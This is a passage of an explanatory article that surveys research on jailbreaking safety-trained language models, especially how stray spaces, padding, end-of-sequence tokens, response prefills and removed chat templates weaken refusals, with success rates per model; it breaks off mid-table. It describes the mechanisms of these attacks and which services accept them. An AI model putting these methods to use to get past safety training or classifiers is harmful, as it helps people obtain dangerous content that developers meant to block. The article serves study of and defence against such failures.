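# Prefixes that weaken a language model's safety training without an adversarial prompt

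## What are safety training, refusals and prefixes?

A language model is a program that predicts text, and a chat model is a language model that developers have trained to answer people in conversation. Developers usually add safety training, a stage of fine-tuning, often with human feedback, that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. A jailbreak is any input or setting that makes a safety-trained model give help it would otherwise refuse. The best-known jailbreaks are prompts written for that purpose. Researchers have also reported that refusals can weaken after text that contains no request, such as a space, some padding, a long ordinary essay, or a few words at the start of the model's own answer. Each of these is a prefix, meaning text or tokens placed before the request or before the part of the answer that the model writes itself. A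 token is the unit in which a model handles text, usually a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark.

### How developers make a chat model

In the first stage, pretraining, developers run a very large body of text through the model and adjust its parameters so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, a base model may answer it or write more questions, since web pages contain both patterns. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token of a web page is a different aim from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

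OpenAI's remedy, a family of models called InstructGPT, set the pattern for later chat models. A team of 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers fine-tuned the base model GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers. This step is called instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning. The contractors then ranked several model answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. Finally, the language model answered about 31,000 more prompts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it towards answers that the reward model scored highly. The ranking and reinforcement learning together are called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which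 has 175 billion.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a simpler way to use the same kind of comparison. The method trains the language model directly on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, using an ordinary classification loss instead of reinforcement learning.

Recent pipelines combine several of these methods. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the data and intermediate versions for every stage of a model family from the Allen Institute for AI. They pretrained the base model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained it on 100 billion tokens that favour mathematics, code and question answering, and then on long documents. Instruction tuning and direct preference optimisation followed. The final stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which replaces the learned reward model with a fixed rule that checks the answer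 (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026). The 32-billion-parameter version took about 47 days to reach the finished base model and about nine more days for the later stages.

Safety training is a small part of those nine days. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reused Olmo 3's instruction tuning and preference stages, lists 2.1 million examples for instruction tuning and 150,000 pairs for the preference stage. CoCoNot, one of the safety datasets in the mix, supplies 10,957 of the examples and 2,203 of the pairs. Safety data typically contains refusals of harmful prompts and helpful answers to harmless ones. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, also mixed in general instruction data, because otherwise almost all the short task requests in its data were paired with refusals.

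Developers no longer aim only for flat refusals. The October version of OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a document on how its models should behave, provides for "refusal or safe completion", where a safe completion is an answer that helps only as far as is safe. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* also distinguishes hard rules, which neither users nor developers can override, from defaults, which they can change. Requests for help in making a bomb fall under a hard rule, but a user can override the default against abusive language by asking for a roast. Experiments on refusals therefore need requests covered by hard rules, because otherwise a changed answer may be one that the developer allows.

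### A refusal is a likely continuation

A chat model writes its answer one token at a time. At step *t* it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability

P(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1)),

where x is the whole input, y_1 to y_(t−1) are the answer tokens so far, and y_t is the candidate for the next place. The software picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the sequence, and the model computes the next distribution. A refusal comes out of the same procedure as a recipe or a poem. It appears when words of refusal are the likely continuation of the input.

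Safety training often teaches a model to give refusal tokens a high probability straight after a harmful prompt (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026, *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*). Older models began almost all their responses to such prompts with the same few words. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested two models on a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma-7B-1.1-IT began with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

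The formula also shows how a prefix could matter at all. Every token in x can shift the probability of a refusal, including tokens that mean nothing to a human reader. Whether a given token does so, and by how much, is a matter for experiment. A person can also intervene on the other side of the formula, by writing the first *k* tokens of the answer. The model then starts at the next place, with

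P(y_(k+1) | x, ŷ_1, …, ŷ_k),

where the hats mark tokens that the model did not choose. Such an opening is a response prefill. If it reads like the start of a helpful answer, Struppek and colleagues argue, words of refusal become a less likely continuation.

A hosted service may have other barriers besides the model's own refusal. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* describes separate safety classifiers on Claude Fable 5.2, and a customer can have a declined request run again on another model. A prefix that weakens the model's refusal may not affect these classifiers.

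### One complete input, and the places where a prefix can stand

The x in the formula contains more than the user's words. Software wraps them in a chat template, the fixed markers that separate system, user and assistant text. Developers fine-tune each model with a particular template, and two models built on the same base can have different ones. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatBug*, write a single-turn input as

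x = b ⊕ r₁ ⊕ m ⊕ e ⊕ b ⊕ r₂,

where ⊕ joins two stretches of tokens. Here b is a marker that opens a turn, r₁ the label for the user, m the message, e a marker that closes the turn, and r₂ the label for the assistant.

A guide from OpenAI (2025) to the format of its gpt-oss models gives a harmless example in which the message m is "What is 2 + 2?". A marker for the start of a message, the word "user" and a marker for the start of the content come before m. An end marker, a new start marker and the word "assistant" come after it. This is a complete input, although OpenAI recommends putting a system message first, with the model's identity, the current date and the desired amount of reasoning. The input ends with "assistant" because the most likely continuation is then an answer. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation of a widely used software library, warns that without this last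 label a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

A prefix can stand in four places:

p₁ ⊕ b ⊕ r₁ ⊕ p₂ ⊕ m ⊕ e ⊕ b ⊕ r₂ ⊕ p₃ ⊕ p₄

The first, p₁, is before the template, where padding tokens often end up. Padding is filler that makes several inputs the same length so that a computer can process them together, and the model should ignore it. The second, p₂, is inside the user's turn but before the request, where a person might paste an essay. The third, p₃, is at the end of the template, where a stray space can slip in after the assistant label. The fourth, p₄, is at the start of the answer, where a response prefill goes.

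The last two places are adjacent, and a simple template puts nothing between them, so a space after the assistant label counts in the formula as a one-token response prefill. Models that reason before they answer have more structure here. A gpt-oss model opens one channel for its reasoning and later another for its final answer, so p₄ can mean the start of either. Hugging Face's software also distinguishes the two. Prefilling the answer closes the reasoning block before the model begins to write, while prefilling the reasoning leaves it open.

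### What "without an adversarial prompt" can mean

A prompt might be called adversarial because it instructs the model or assigns it a role, because someone optimised it by searching for wording that breaks refusals, or because its author intends harm. An ordinary prompt can meet some of these criteria without meeting the others.

| Text | Instructs or assigns a role? | Optimised? | Harmful intent? |
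|---|---|---|---|
| Stray space | No | No | Often none; a software error is enough |
| Long essay before the request | No | No | Depends on who adds it, and why |
| Role-play prompt | Yes | Usually not | Usually, if it serves a harmful request |
| Optimised suffix, a string that a search program finds and adds after the request | Not in readable words | Yes | Yes, outside research |
| Response prefill | Usually not | Usually not | Depends on the opening and the request |

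The stray space is the clearest case of an effect that nobody planned. Lin, Brown and colleagues (2024) discovered it through an error in another experiment. In *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, they present it as a way to probe models rather than as a practical attack.

Response prefills also have ordinary uses. Hugging Face's example starts the answer with the opening of a data record so that the model completes the record in the right format. Mistral AI's *Prefix Use Cases* starts an answer with a French phrase to keep the model writing in French. Struppek and colleagues used the same mechanism to attack models, with openings that imply agreement to a harmful request. Their prompt contained only the harmful request, so in a narrow sense they had no adversarial prompt, but they certainly simulated an adversary. Whether their prefills were "optimised" is also a matter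 of degree. They ran no search over tokens, but they prepared 23 types of prefill with five variants each, and one of their measures counts the attack on a request as successful if any of the 115 prefills works, which is a mild form of selection.

A prefill differs from what NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls prefix injection, in which the user asks the model to begin its answer with a confirmation. That request is an instruction in the user's turn, and the model can decline it. With a prefill, the confirmation is already in the model's answer when the model starts generating.

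NIST also defines a jailbreak by intention, as an attack meant to get round restrictions on a model's output. A harmful answer after an accidental space doesn't count as a jailbreak under this definition, though it does under the definition by effect. The definition by effect is more useful for explaining what a model does, because the probability of each token, P(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1)), depends on the tokens before it and not on the author's purpose. A non-instructional prefix is therefore one that asks for nothing, assigns no role and did not come from optimisation, whatever its author intended. Intention still matters for working out who would use a prefix and whether they could.

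### Who can write in each place

A person's control over a model's input and output depends on how they access it. An app user types into a chat window. An API (application programming interface) customer uses a program to send requests to a company's servers. Someone who runs an open-weight model has downloaded its parameters and controls all of its input and output.

| Place | App user | API customer | Person running an open-weight model |
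|---|---|---|---|
| Before the template | No | Usually not | Yes |
| Before the request, in the user's turn | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| End of the template | No | Usually not | Yes |
| Start of the answer | No | On some services | Yes |

API customers can usually write the system message as well, but the provider's software adds the markers. According to OpenAI's guide, people who use gpt-oss through such a service need not worry about the format, but people who build their own system must follow it. In 2024, Jiang and colleagues were able to test a changed template on GPT-3.5 but not on Gemini or Claude, whose interfaces did not allow it. An app user who knows the markers might also be able to add them by typing them into a message, because the same researchers observed that many models may not check whether a message respects the format.

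Providers now differ most over whether customers can write the start of the model's answer, which is called prefill. DeepSeek allows it through *Chat Prefix Completion (Beta)*, and Mistral AI and Huawei Cloud document similar features. Anthropic supports prefill on some models and returns an error on others, including its newest, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2.

With an open-weight model, there is no provider between the user and the model. Struppek and colleagues note that the user can switch off any outside filter, which leaves the model's own training as the main safeguard. Accidental errors in the template are also more likely, because the user's own software has to assemble it. Lin and colleagues found that templates are often poorly documented, and they point out that someone could alter a template in a shared software library without changing the model's parameters.

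### Attack success rate and baseline

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, under a stated scoring rule and number of tries. The baseline is the same measurement without the prefix.

A judge (a person, a word list or another model) applies the scoring rule and sometimes makes mistakes. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates involve rates that measure different things. The number of tries alone can make a large difference to the rate. A model that gives a harmful answer once in a hundred independent tries will give at least one in 115 tries about 69% of the time, even without a prefix. For this reason, Struppek and colleagues, who had 115 prefills for each request, also sent each request 115 times without a prefill.

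## What did earlier jailbreak research find?

The claims about prefixes grew out of jailbreak research from 2023 and 2024. That research tested models that are now several generations old, including GPT-4, Llama 2 and early Claude models, so the success rates it reported are out of date. The explanations researchers proposed at the time are still in use.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

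Soon after ChatGPT's release, users began sharing jailbreak prompts on social media without knowing much about why they worked. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two ways safety training can fail.

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" attributes some jailbreaks to competing objectives. Developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. Suppose a developer has trained a model never to reveal how a film ends. A user asks it to begin its answer with "In the final scene," and then to discuss the film. The requested wording is harmless in itself, and instruction tuning has taught the model to follow such requests. Once the answer has begun that way, a refusal would be an odd continuation, so pretraining favours revealing the ending.

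Wei and colleagues traced the conflict to the training objective itself. For InstructGPT, the objective in the reinforcement learning stage has roughly this form:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) + γ · E[log π(z)]

Here π is the model in training, r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to input x, π₀ is the model before this stage, and z is a piece of pretraining text. KL measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and β and γ are weights. The reward term can favour refusals, while the other two terms keep the model close to what it learned earlier. A larger model trained on the same objective has the same conflict, so the researchers did not expect scale to remove it.

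Their other explanation, mismatched generalisation, is that pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. Suppose the developer taught the film rule only with questions in plain English, and a user asks about the ending in Morse code. A model that learned Morse code in pretraining can read the question, but it has never seen the rule applied to a question in Morse code. The main example in *Jailbroken* was Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. In an attack that used Base64, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of harmful requests. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for only 3%, mostly because it could not make sense of the input.

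Wei and colleagues tried 30 jailbreak methods on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests from the developers' own safety tests, and labelled the answers by hand. Some tests varied how the user's message asked the model to begin its answer. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to seven requests (22%) when the message asked for an eager opening, two (6%) when it asked for "Hello!", and one (3%) without any attack. The content of the opening therefore seems to have mattered. Claude v1.3 refused every request under all three conditions.

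In these tests, the researchers used prefix injection, not response prefills. They also had no access to the models' parameters or training data, so they could confirm their two explanations only indirectly.

### Why an optimised suffix aims at the first phrase

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) looked for a way to make a model begin its reply agreeably without asking it to. They left the harmful request unchanged and added an optimised suffix. Later papers call the method GCG, short for greedy coordinate gradient.

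Zou and colleagues searched for suffixes that made the model more likely to produce a target phrase, which agreed to the request and repeated it. For a harmless request about bread, the phrase would be "Sure, here is how to bake bread". A complete harmful answer would be a poor target because it fixes one wording among many possible answers and fits only one request. "Sure" alone is too loose, because a suffix that told the model to forget the request and tell a joke would also make that word more likely.

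In symbols, let a₁, …, a_k be the tokens of that phrase and x_s the complete input with suffix s. The program looks for a suffix that makes this loss small:

L(s) = − [log P(a₁ | x_s) + log P(a₂ | x_s, a₁) + … + log P(a_k | x_s, a₁, …, a_(k−1))]

The loss is small when the model is likely to produce the whole phrase, and it doesn't depend on anything after a_k. The researchers relied on the model to keep complying once it had agreed.

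Adversarial suffixes often worked on requests and models they were not optimised for. A suffix optimised on 25 requests for Llama-2-7B-Chat worked on 84% of 100 new ones. Suffixes optimised on small open-weight models also transferred to commercial models that were not used in the search. Across 388 requests, at least one of several suffixes succeeded on 86.6% with GPT-3.5, 46.9% with GPT-4 and 2.1% with Claude 2. Asking the model to begin its answer with "Sure, here's", without a suffix, succeeded on only 5.7% with GPT-3.5 and 13.1% with GPT-4, compared with 1.8% and 8.0% for the request alone.

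Optimised suffixes probably do more than force the model's first phrase. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) made 1,200 of them for a small Gemma 2 model and combined them with response prefills. Most made the prefill more effective than random suffixes did, even though the prefill already supplied the agreeable opening. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026) add in *Sockpuppetting* that optimised suffixes sometimes work even when the model never produces the target phrase.

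The size of the effect is also less certain than the original figures suggest. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis found published success rates for GCG on Llama-2-7B of 88%, 68%, 43%, 33% and 23.7%. The 88% is the rate on the 25 requests used in the search. Zou and colleagues got 56% when they optimised a separate suffix for each request. When Dotsinski and Eustratiadis reran the attack on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-7B, they found success rates close to those without an attack. However, they had reimplemented the method, and they warn that their early stopping rule may have weakened it.

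### Writing the opening instead of searching for it

If the opening of a response largely determines whether the model complies, a person who controls the model's whole input can write that opening directly instead of searching for a suffix that elicits it. *Bypassing the Safety Training of Open-Source LLMs with Priming Attacks* (Vega, Chaudhary and colleagues, December 2023) did this by prefilling the response, a method it called "priming". Given 15 examples, a base model without safety training wrote each opening in about a second, whereas optimising a suffix could take one to two hours per request.

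The experiment used 485 harmful requests and compared three conditions: no prefill, a plain phrase of agreement, and a longer opening that broke off mid-sentence, just before the requested content. The researchers expected that a model would be less likely to refuse partway through a sentence. To measure success, they used Llama Guard, a model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe. On Llama-2-7B, the success rate was 66% with the longer opening, roughly 20% with the plain phrase, and zero with no prefill. The paper's headline figure of "up to 3.3×" is the ratio of the first two rates.

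On the Vicuna models, which had weaker safety training, the plain phrase already worked about 85% of the time, and the longer opening added less than one percentage point. The results also depend on the judge. When one of the researchers labelled the Llama-2-7B answers by hand, they counted 91% as harmful with the longer opening and 35% with the plain phrase. Vega and colleagues scored compliance rather than quality, and they noted that many of the harmful answers were vague or possibly wrong.

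Priming removed the need for the instruction and the search, but the attacker still had to supply adversarial text. That text went in the model's answer instead of the prompt, and it was openly about the harmful request.

### Attacks fitted to one model, and attacks without any text

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, tested how well simple attacks work when the attacker adapts them to each model. They call an attack adaptive if someone designs it against a particular defence, for example by using the token probabilities that some interfaces return. On 50 harmful requests, with GPT-4 as the judge, they reached a 100% attack success rate on many models, including GPT-4o, Llama-3-Instruct-8B, Claude 3 and 3.5, and R2D2, a model trained to withstand attacks. On the Claude models, prefilling the response was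 enough, with no search. The attacks still relied on a written adversarial template, and the attacker chose the method after learning each model's weaknesses. The 100% rate therefore measures the success of a determined attacker and doesn't estimate how often an accidental change would matter.

In *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-Source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (2023), Huang, Gupta and colleagues left the harmful request unchanged and varied the decoding settings, which determine how the software picks each token from the model's probabilities. They also tried removing the system prompt, where developers sometimes put safety instructions.

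Temperature, one of these settings, shows why this can work. At temperature T, the software replaces each probability P(v) with a value proportional to P(v)^(1/T). Suppose the model gives 99% to a token that starts a refusal and 1% to one that starts an answer. At T = 2, the software uses the square roots, 0.995 and 0.1, so the answer's share rises to about 9% even though the model is the same. Huang and colleagues searched over 49 settings, so the fair baseline would be 49 tries at the ordinary setting.

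The effect persists in newer open-weight models, but it is milder. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including Qwen3.8-27B and three from the Gemma 4 family, on prompts that each model had refused when the software always picked the most likely token. At T = 2, an average of 91.9% of the new answers were still refusals. With ten answers per prompt, the models gave at least one coherent answer that wasn't a refusal for 14.5% to 38.2% of the prompts, depending on the model. These figures somewhat overstate the danger, because some of the refused prompts were harmless and not every answer to a harmful prompt is itself harmful.

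The amount of adversarial material fell over this period, though not in strict order of date:

| Work | Attacker's text in the prompt | Attacker's text in the answer | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, opening tests | Instruction on how to begin | None | None |
| Zou and colleagues | Optimised suffix | None | Over tokens |
| Huang and colleagues | None | None | Over decoding settings |
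| Vega and colleagues | None | Start of a harmful answer | None |
| Andriushchenko and colleagues | Adversarial template | Agreeable opening, on Claude | On some models |

### How current models fare against the older attacks

The strongest commercial models now resist most of these methods. *For Research Purpose Only*, a paper from November 2026, tested four established attacks for comparison on GPT-5.6 Sol with 50 harmful requests, and all four had a 0% success rate. The paper's own newer attack had a 38% success rate. Suffixes also transfer much less well between models than they used to. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) optimised them on a small Qwen3 model and found success rates below 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. That experiment tested whether planted text could divert an AI agent from its task,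 so it is only indirect evidence about refusals.

Part of the improvement comes from outside the model. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) used 28 jailbreaks on Claude models and reports that most do not get past Anthropic's current classifiers. The newest Claude models also reject response prefills, which blocks the attack Andriushchenko and colleagues used. Struppek and colleagues found in 2026 that prefills still work on open-weight models.

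Some companies' models resist jailbreaks better than others. In August 2026, the *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported many universal jailbreaks (methods that work across a range of harmful requests) for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI describes its later GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. Failure to find a jailbreak does not prove that none exists, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also says that its experts took 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model as in another released six months earlier.

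### What a prefix without adversarial content would add

Huang and colleagues had already shown that an attack needs no adversarial text. But raising the temperature, as they did, makes all unlikely continuations more likely, including harmful answers, regardless of what the model has learned about refusing. Putting a space or an essay before a request doesn't change how tokens are sampled, so it can only have an effect if the unrelated text makes the model assign refusals a lower probability. None of the five works in the table tested this directly.

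*Jailbroken* includes two tests that come close to using a non-instructional prefix. The "Hello!" opening had almost no effect, but "distractors", which place the harmful request among many unrelated ones, produced harmful answers to 44% of requests on GPT-4 and 47% on Claude v1.3. The unrelated requests are instructions, however, so distractors don't qualify as a non-instructional prefix, and they may work by giving the model other things to do.

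Competing objectives predicts that a response prefill will have an effect, because continuing the prefill coherently conflicts with refusing. It does not predict an effect from a space, padding or an ordinary essay, since none of these pushes the model towards complying. Mismatched generalisation is a better candidate for those prefixes. If the harmful requests in safety training nearly always come at the start of a message, a request that follows ten pages of local history is unlike them, even though the model can still read it. If this explanation is right, the effect should differ between models with different safety data, and it should shrink when developers add harmful requests with such prefixes, paired with refusals, to the training set.

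The weakness of mismatched generalisation as an explanation is that it does not specify in advance how unusual an input must be to cause a failure. Safety training can include only a tiny fraction of possible essays, so the explanation could account for a failure after any of them, and a successful refusal would not count against it. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tested the idea by combining attack techniques that a model can resist one at a time, but these combinations are adversarial, so the results cannot show whether the idea explains failures after an empty prefix. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the two explanations as a prominent hypothesis and the causes of these failures as still poorly understood. The stray space is a useful test case because an input can be unusual for a model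 without looking unusual to a reader. A space after the assistant label is almost invisible on a screen, but the training data of a model fine-tuned on one fixed template may never have included a token in that position.

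## Can spaces, padding or a changed chat template weaken refusals?

In several open-weight models from 2023 and 2024, a single stray space turned most refusals into answers. Lin and colleagues discovered this by accident on Vicuna-7B, with a space after the assistant label. Their follow-up study is strong evidence that a prefix containing no instructions can weaken refusals. Later studies tested padding, other special tokens and templates with parts missing. The results vary widely between models, and some of the largest figures depend on how the researchers scored the answers.

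### A space after the assistant label

Lin and colleagues gave 14 open-weight models 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a benchmark that Zou and colleagues built for their work on optimised suffixes. They tested each model first with its default template and then with a space added to the end of the template. They counted an answer as harmful unless it contained a phrase from a list of refusals, such as "I cannot".

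| Model | Baseline | With a space |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 21% | 58% |
| Qwen2-72B | 0% | 37% |
| Falcon-7B | 73% | 84% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 0% |

Size did not protect models, as Mixtral-8x7B, one of the two large models in the study, went from 22% to 79%. A model's training seems to have mattered more. The original Llama-7B went from 1% to 92%, while its successors Llama-2 and Llama-3 hardly changed. MPT-7B rose from 15% to 21%, which could be chance with 100 requests.

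Lin and colleagues checked the word list by reading 80 of the answers, ten from each of eight models, and agreed with it on 74. The mistakes they describe were refusals in another language, gibberish, and harmless answers, such as a letter supporting a group that the model had been asked to attack. Mistakes at that rate cannot explain a rise from 3% to 100%, but they matter more for the smaller changes. Ten answers per model are also too few to rule out that one model had many more mistakes than the others.

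Falcon's 84% is weak evidence that the space weakens refusals, because the model already failed to refuse 73 of the 100 requests with its ordinary template. Almost any other character at the end of the template raised the rate to nearly 100%. The researchers read answers produced with characters other than a space and found more gibberish, which a word list counts as harmful because it contains no refusal.

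For Vicuna-7B, a space raised the attack success rate only when it came directly before the model's answer, so it acted like a one-token response prefill. A space at the start of the template, just before the request or just after it left the rate at the 3% baseline. Two spaces instead of one between the parts of the template also gave 3%, and line breaks between them gave 1%. The effect also depended on which token came before the answer. Two spaces after the assistant label gave 21% and a tab gave 6%, while some punctuation marks gave 85% or more.

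Adding a space seems to weaken Mistral-7B's refusals much more than it damages the model's output in general. With the space, its rate of harmful answers nearly tripled, while its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell only from 38.7% to 36.3%.

### Why a space can start a list

Lin and colleagues trace the effect to tokenisation, the step in which software splits text into tokens. Tokenisers merge characters that often occur together. In English a space usually comes before a word, so most tokenisers merge the two into a single token, such as " bread". A space is a separate token only in the less common cases where the tokeniser has not merged it with what follows.

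Lone spaces appear mostly in front of numbers. The researchers ran 10,000 samples of web text through six tokenisers and recorded what came after each lone space. It was a number at least 96% of the time for five of the tokenisers, and 53% of the time for Falcon's. So a model learns during pretraining to predict a number after a lone space.

A number at the start of an answer usually opens a list. Lists are common in chat data. In a collection of about 365,000 chatbot answers with refusals already removed, 27% contained a list starting with "1." Refusals rarely take that form, so a model that has written "1." in reply to a harmful request is more likely to continue with a first step than with an apology.

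If this explanation is right, adding the space should make the models begin their answers with numbers. None of the nine small models did so without the space. With it, the first token was a number for 98% of requests on Guanaco, 97% on Mistral and 82% on Vicuna. But the original Llama, which had one of the largest rises in harmful answers, still began with a space token, and ChatGLM began mostly with letters. The list explanation therefore fits three of the affected models well but does not explain others. Starting a list also does not guarantee a harmful answer. Mistral began with a number for 97 requests, but only 58 of its answers counted as harmful, so about 40 must have started like a list and still contained a refusal phrase.

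A broader version of the explanation, that the space changes which first tokens are likely, fits more of the data. The researchers compared each model's most probable first tokens with and without the space. The two sets overlapped little in the affected models and were almost the same in Llama-2 and Llama-3.

Llama-2 is a useful comparison because it shares a tokeniser with Vicuna and Guanaco. With its template unchanged, it begins every answer with a space token. Adding a space to the template therefore only supplies the token the model was about to write, and it still refuses. Lin and colleagues suspected that Llama-2 had learned to begin with a space during fine-tuning, so they tested the idea on Vicuna-7B. They fine-tuned two copies on the same 1,000 instructions, but put a space token in front of each sample for only one copy. A space at the end of the template then produced harmful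 answers to 99% of requests on the copy trained without the spaces and 23% on the copy trained with them. This is the best causal evidence in the study, since the copies differed only in those spaces. It fits mismatched generalisation, because the space does the most harm to a model that has never seen one there. The protection was narrow, as other punctuation marks still produced harmful answers from the copy trained with spaces.

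The researchers also used response prefills to test two commercial models of the time. A space did not raise the rate on either model. It stayed at 0% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell from 19% to 15% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The digit 1 raised it to 28% and 58% respectively, as the list explanation would predict. However, a single letter raised the rate on Claude slightly more than the digit did, even though a letter does not start a numbered list.

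Lin and colleagues add a mathematical argument about attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next one. The weight that the last token gives to an earlier token *j* is

A_j = exp(sᵀH x_j) / Σ_r exp(sᵀH x_r),

where s and x_j are the vectors that represent the two tokens, H is a matrix of learned weights, and the sum runs over all tokens, including the last. Suppose that a safe answer depends on attending to certain tokens, and that there are fewer of them than the vectors have dimensions. If H is positive definite, a vector s exists that makes the weights on all these tokens as small as one likes. A final token could therefore, in principle, lead a model to overlook the harmful part of a request. The proof does not show that the vector for a space, or for any real token, comes close to having this property.

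### Padding that the model does not ignore

Software that processes several inputs together also sends the model an attention mask, a list that marks which tokens are real and which are padding. If a programmer leaves out the mask, a model can treat the padding as part of the input. In *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) simulated this error on ten open-weight models by putting up to 128 padding tokens in front of the input and setting the mask so that the models would process the padding.

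They report the effect on refusals for one of the ten, Llama-3.1-8B. The test used 200 requests from HarmBench, another benchmark of harmful requests, with a version of Llama Guard as the judge. With fewer than 32 padding tokens, the model still refused most requests. With 128, it gave harmful answers to 77.5% of them. Enough padding before the input can therefore weaken refusals in at least this model, although a single space before the request had no effect on Vicuna.

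Other models broke down instead. When the researchers asked Llama-2-7B whether it was human, it replied normally with up to four padding tokens, returned nothing with eight, and produced digits, punctuation and stray German words from 16 onwards. Answer quality also collapsed in Llama-2-13B and in a small, early Qwen model. The Gemma models' answers hardly got worse, and in some cases their scores improved. Gibberish does not help anyone do harm, but a word list would have counted it as a success because it contains no refusal.

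The safety test in *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects* does not include a control prefix, such as 128 commas or 128 random words, so it cannot show whether padding tokens have a special effect or whether any long run of odd tokens would do the same. There are signs that padding disrupts the model's answers more generally. When asked whether a grandfather or a grandson was uncomfortable using a phone, Llama-3.1-8B switched between "the grandfather", "the grandson" and "can't be determined" as the padding grew.

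The effect also depends on a masking error, because with a correct mask the model ignores the padding as intended. Himelstein and colleagues point to user forums where programmers describe such errors, so people who write their own software around an open-weight model could realistically make one by accident.

### End-of-sequence tokens after the request

An end-of-sequence token marks where a text stops. In *Mind the Inconspicuous*, Yu, Luo and colleagues (2025) added such tokens after the harmful request, inside the user's turn. They are a prefix only in the wider sense that they come before the model's answer.

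In the 2024 preprint of *Mind the Inconspicuous*, adding the tokens with no other attack raised the attack success rate on 128 AdvBench requests from 0% to 71% for Vicuna-7B and from 1% to 69% for Tulu-2-7B, another fine-tuned Llama model. The rate rose by 1 to 11 percentage points for the other six models in the main comparison. An answer counted as harmful only if it passed both a word list and a check by ChatGPT, a stricter rule than the one in the study of spaces.

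These rates come from more tries than the baseline. The researchers added one to 19 tokens to each request and counted a success if any of the 19 versions worked, but they sent the unchanged request only once. At a success rate of 1% per try, 19 independent tries would succeed at least once on about 17% of requests. Extra tries could therefore account for all the smaller rises, but they don't explain Vicuna's 71% well. That would require a success rate of about 6% per try, which should have produced harmful answers to around eight of the 128 baseline requests, but none of them did.

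Yu and colleagues compared different kinds of token, which the padding study did not. They combined each kind with GPTFuzzer, a program that searches for adversarial prompts, and tested the combinations on Gemma-2B. End-of-sequence tokens helped the attack most, and two other kinds of special token helped a little. Commas, full stops, common words, rare tokens and padding tokens made the attack less successful. At least on this model, the effect depended on which token was added, not just on the extra length. The comparison covers only one small model, and the prompts were adversarial.

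The preprint attributes the effect to a shift in the model's internal representation of the request towards the boundary between requests it refuses and those it answers. The shift is erratic, so five tokens could succeed on a request where six failed. The researchers therefore tried every number of tokens up to 19.

The final version extends the work to 16 open-weight models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. Yu and colleagues also found that OpenAI, Anthropic and the provider of Qwen did not filter end-of-sequence tokens out of customers' requests, and concluded that these services were similarly vulnerable. The attack requires a service to let the tokens through, but this finding does not measure how often a refusal would fail.

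### Removing or replacing the template

Jiang and colleagues made a larger change. In *ChatBug*, they removed all the markers and role labels and gave the model only the text of the request. They used the full AdvBench set of 520 requests and scored the answers twice, with a word list and with Llama Guard 2. (*ChatBug* also covers response prefills, which leave the template as it is.)

| Model | Word list: with template | Word list: without | Llama Guard 2: with template | Llama Guard 2: without |
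|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 5.6% | 90.6% | 3.7% | 40.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 24.0% | 65.2% | 22.9% | 55.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.4% | 17.1% | 0.0% | 12.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.1% | 65.4% | 0.0% | 50.0% |
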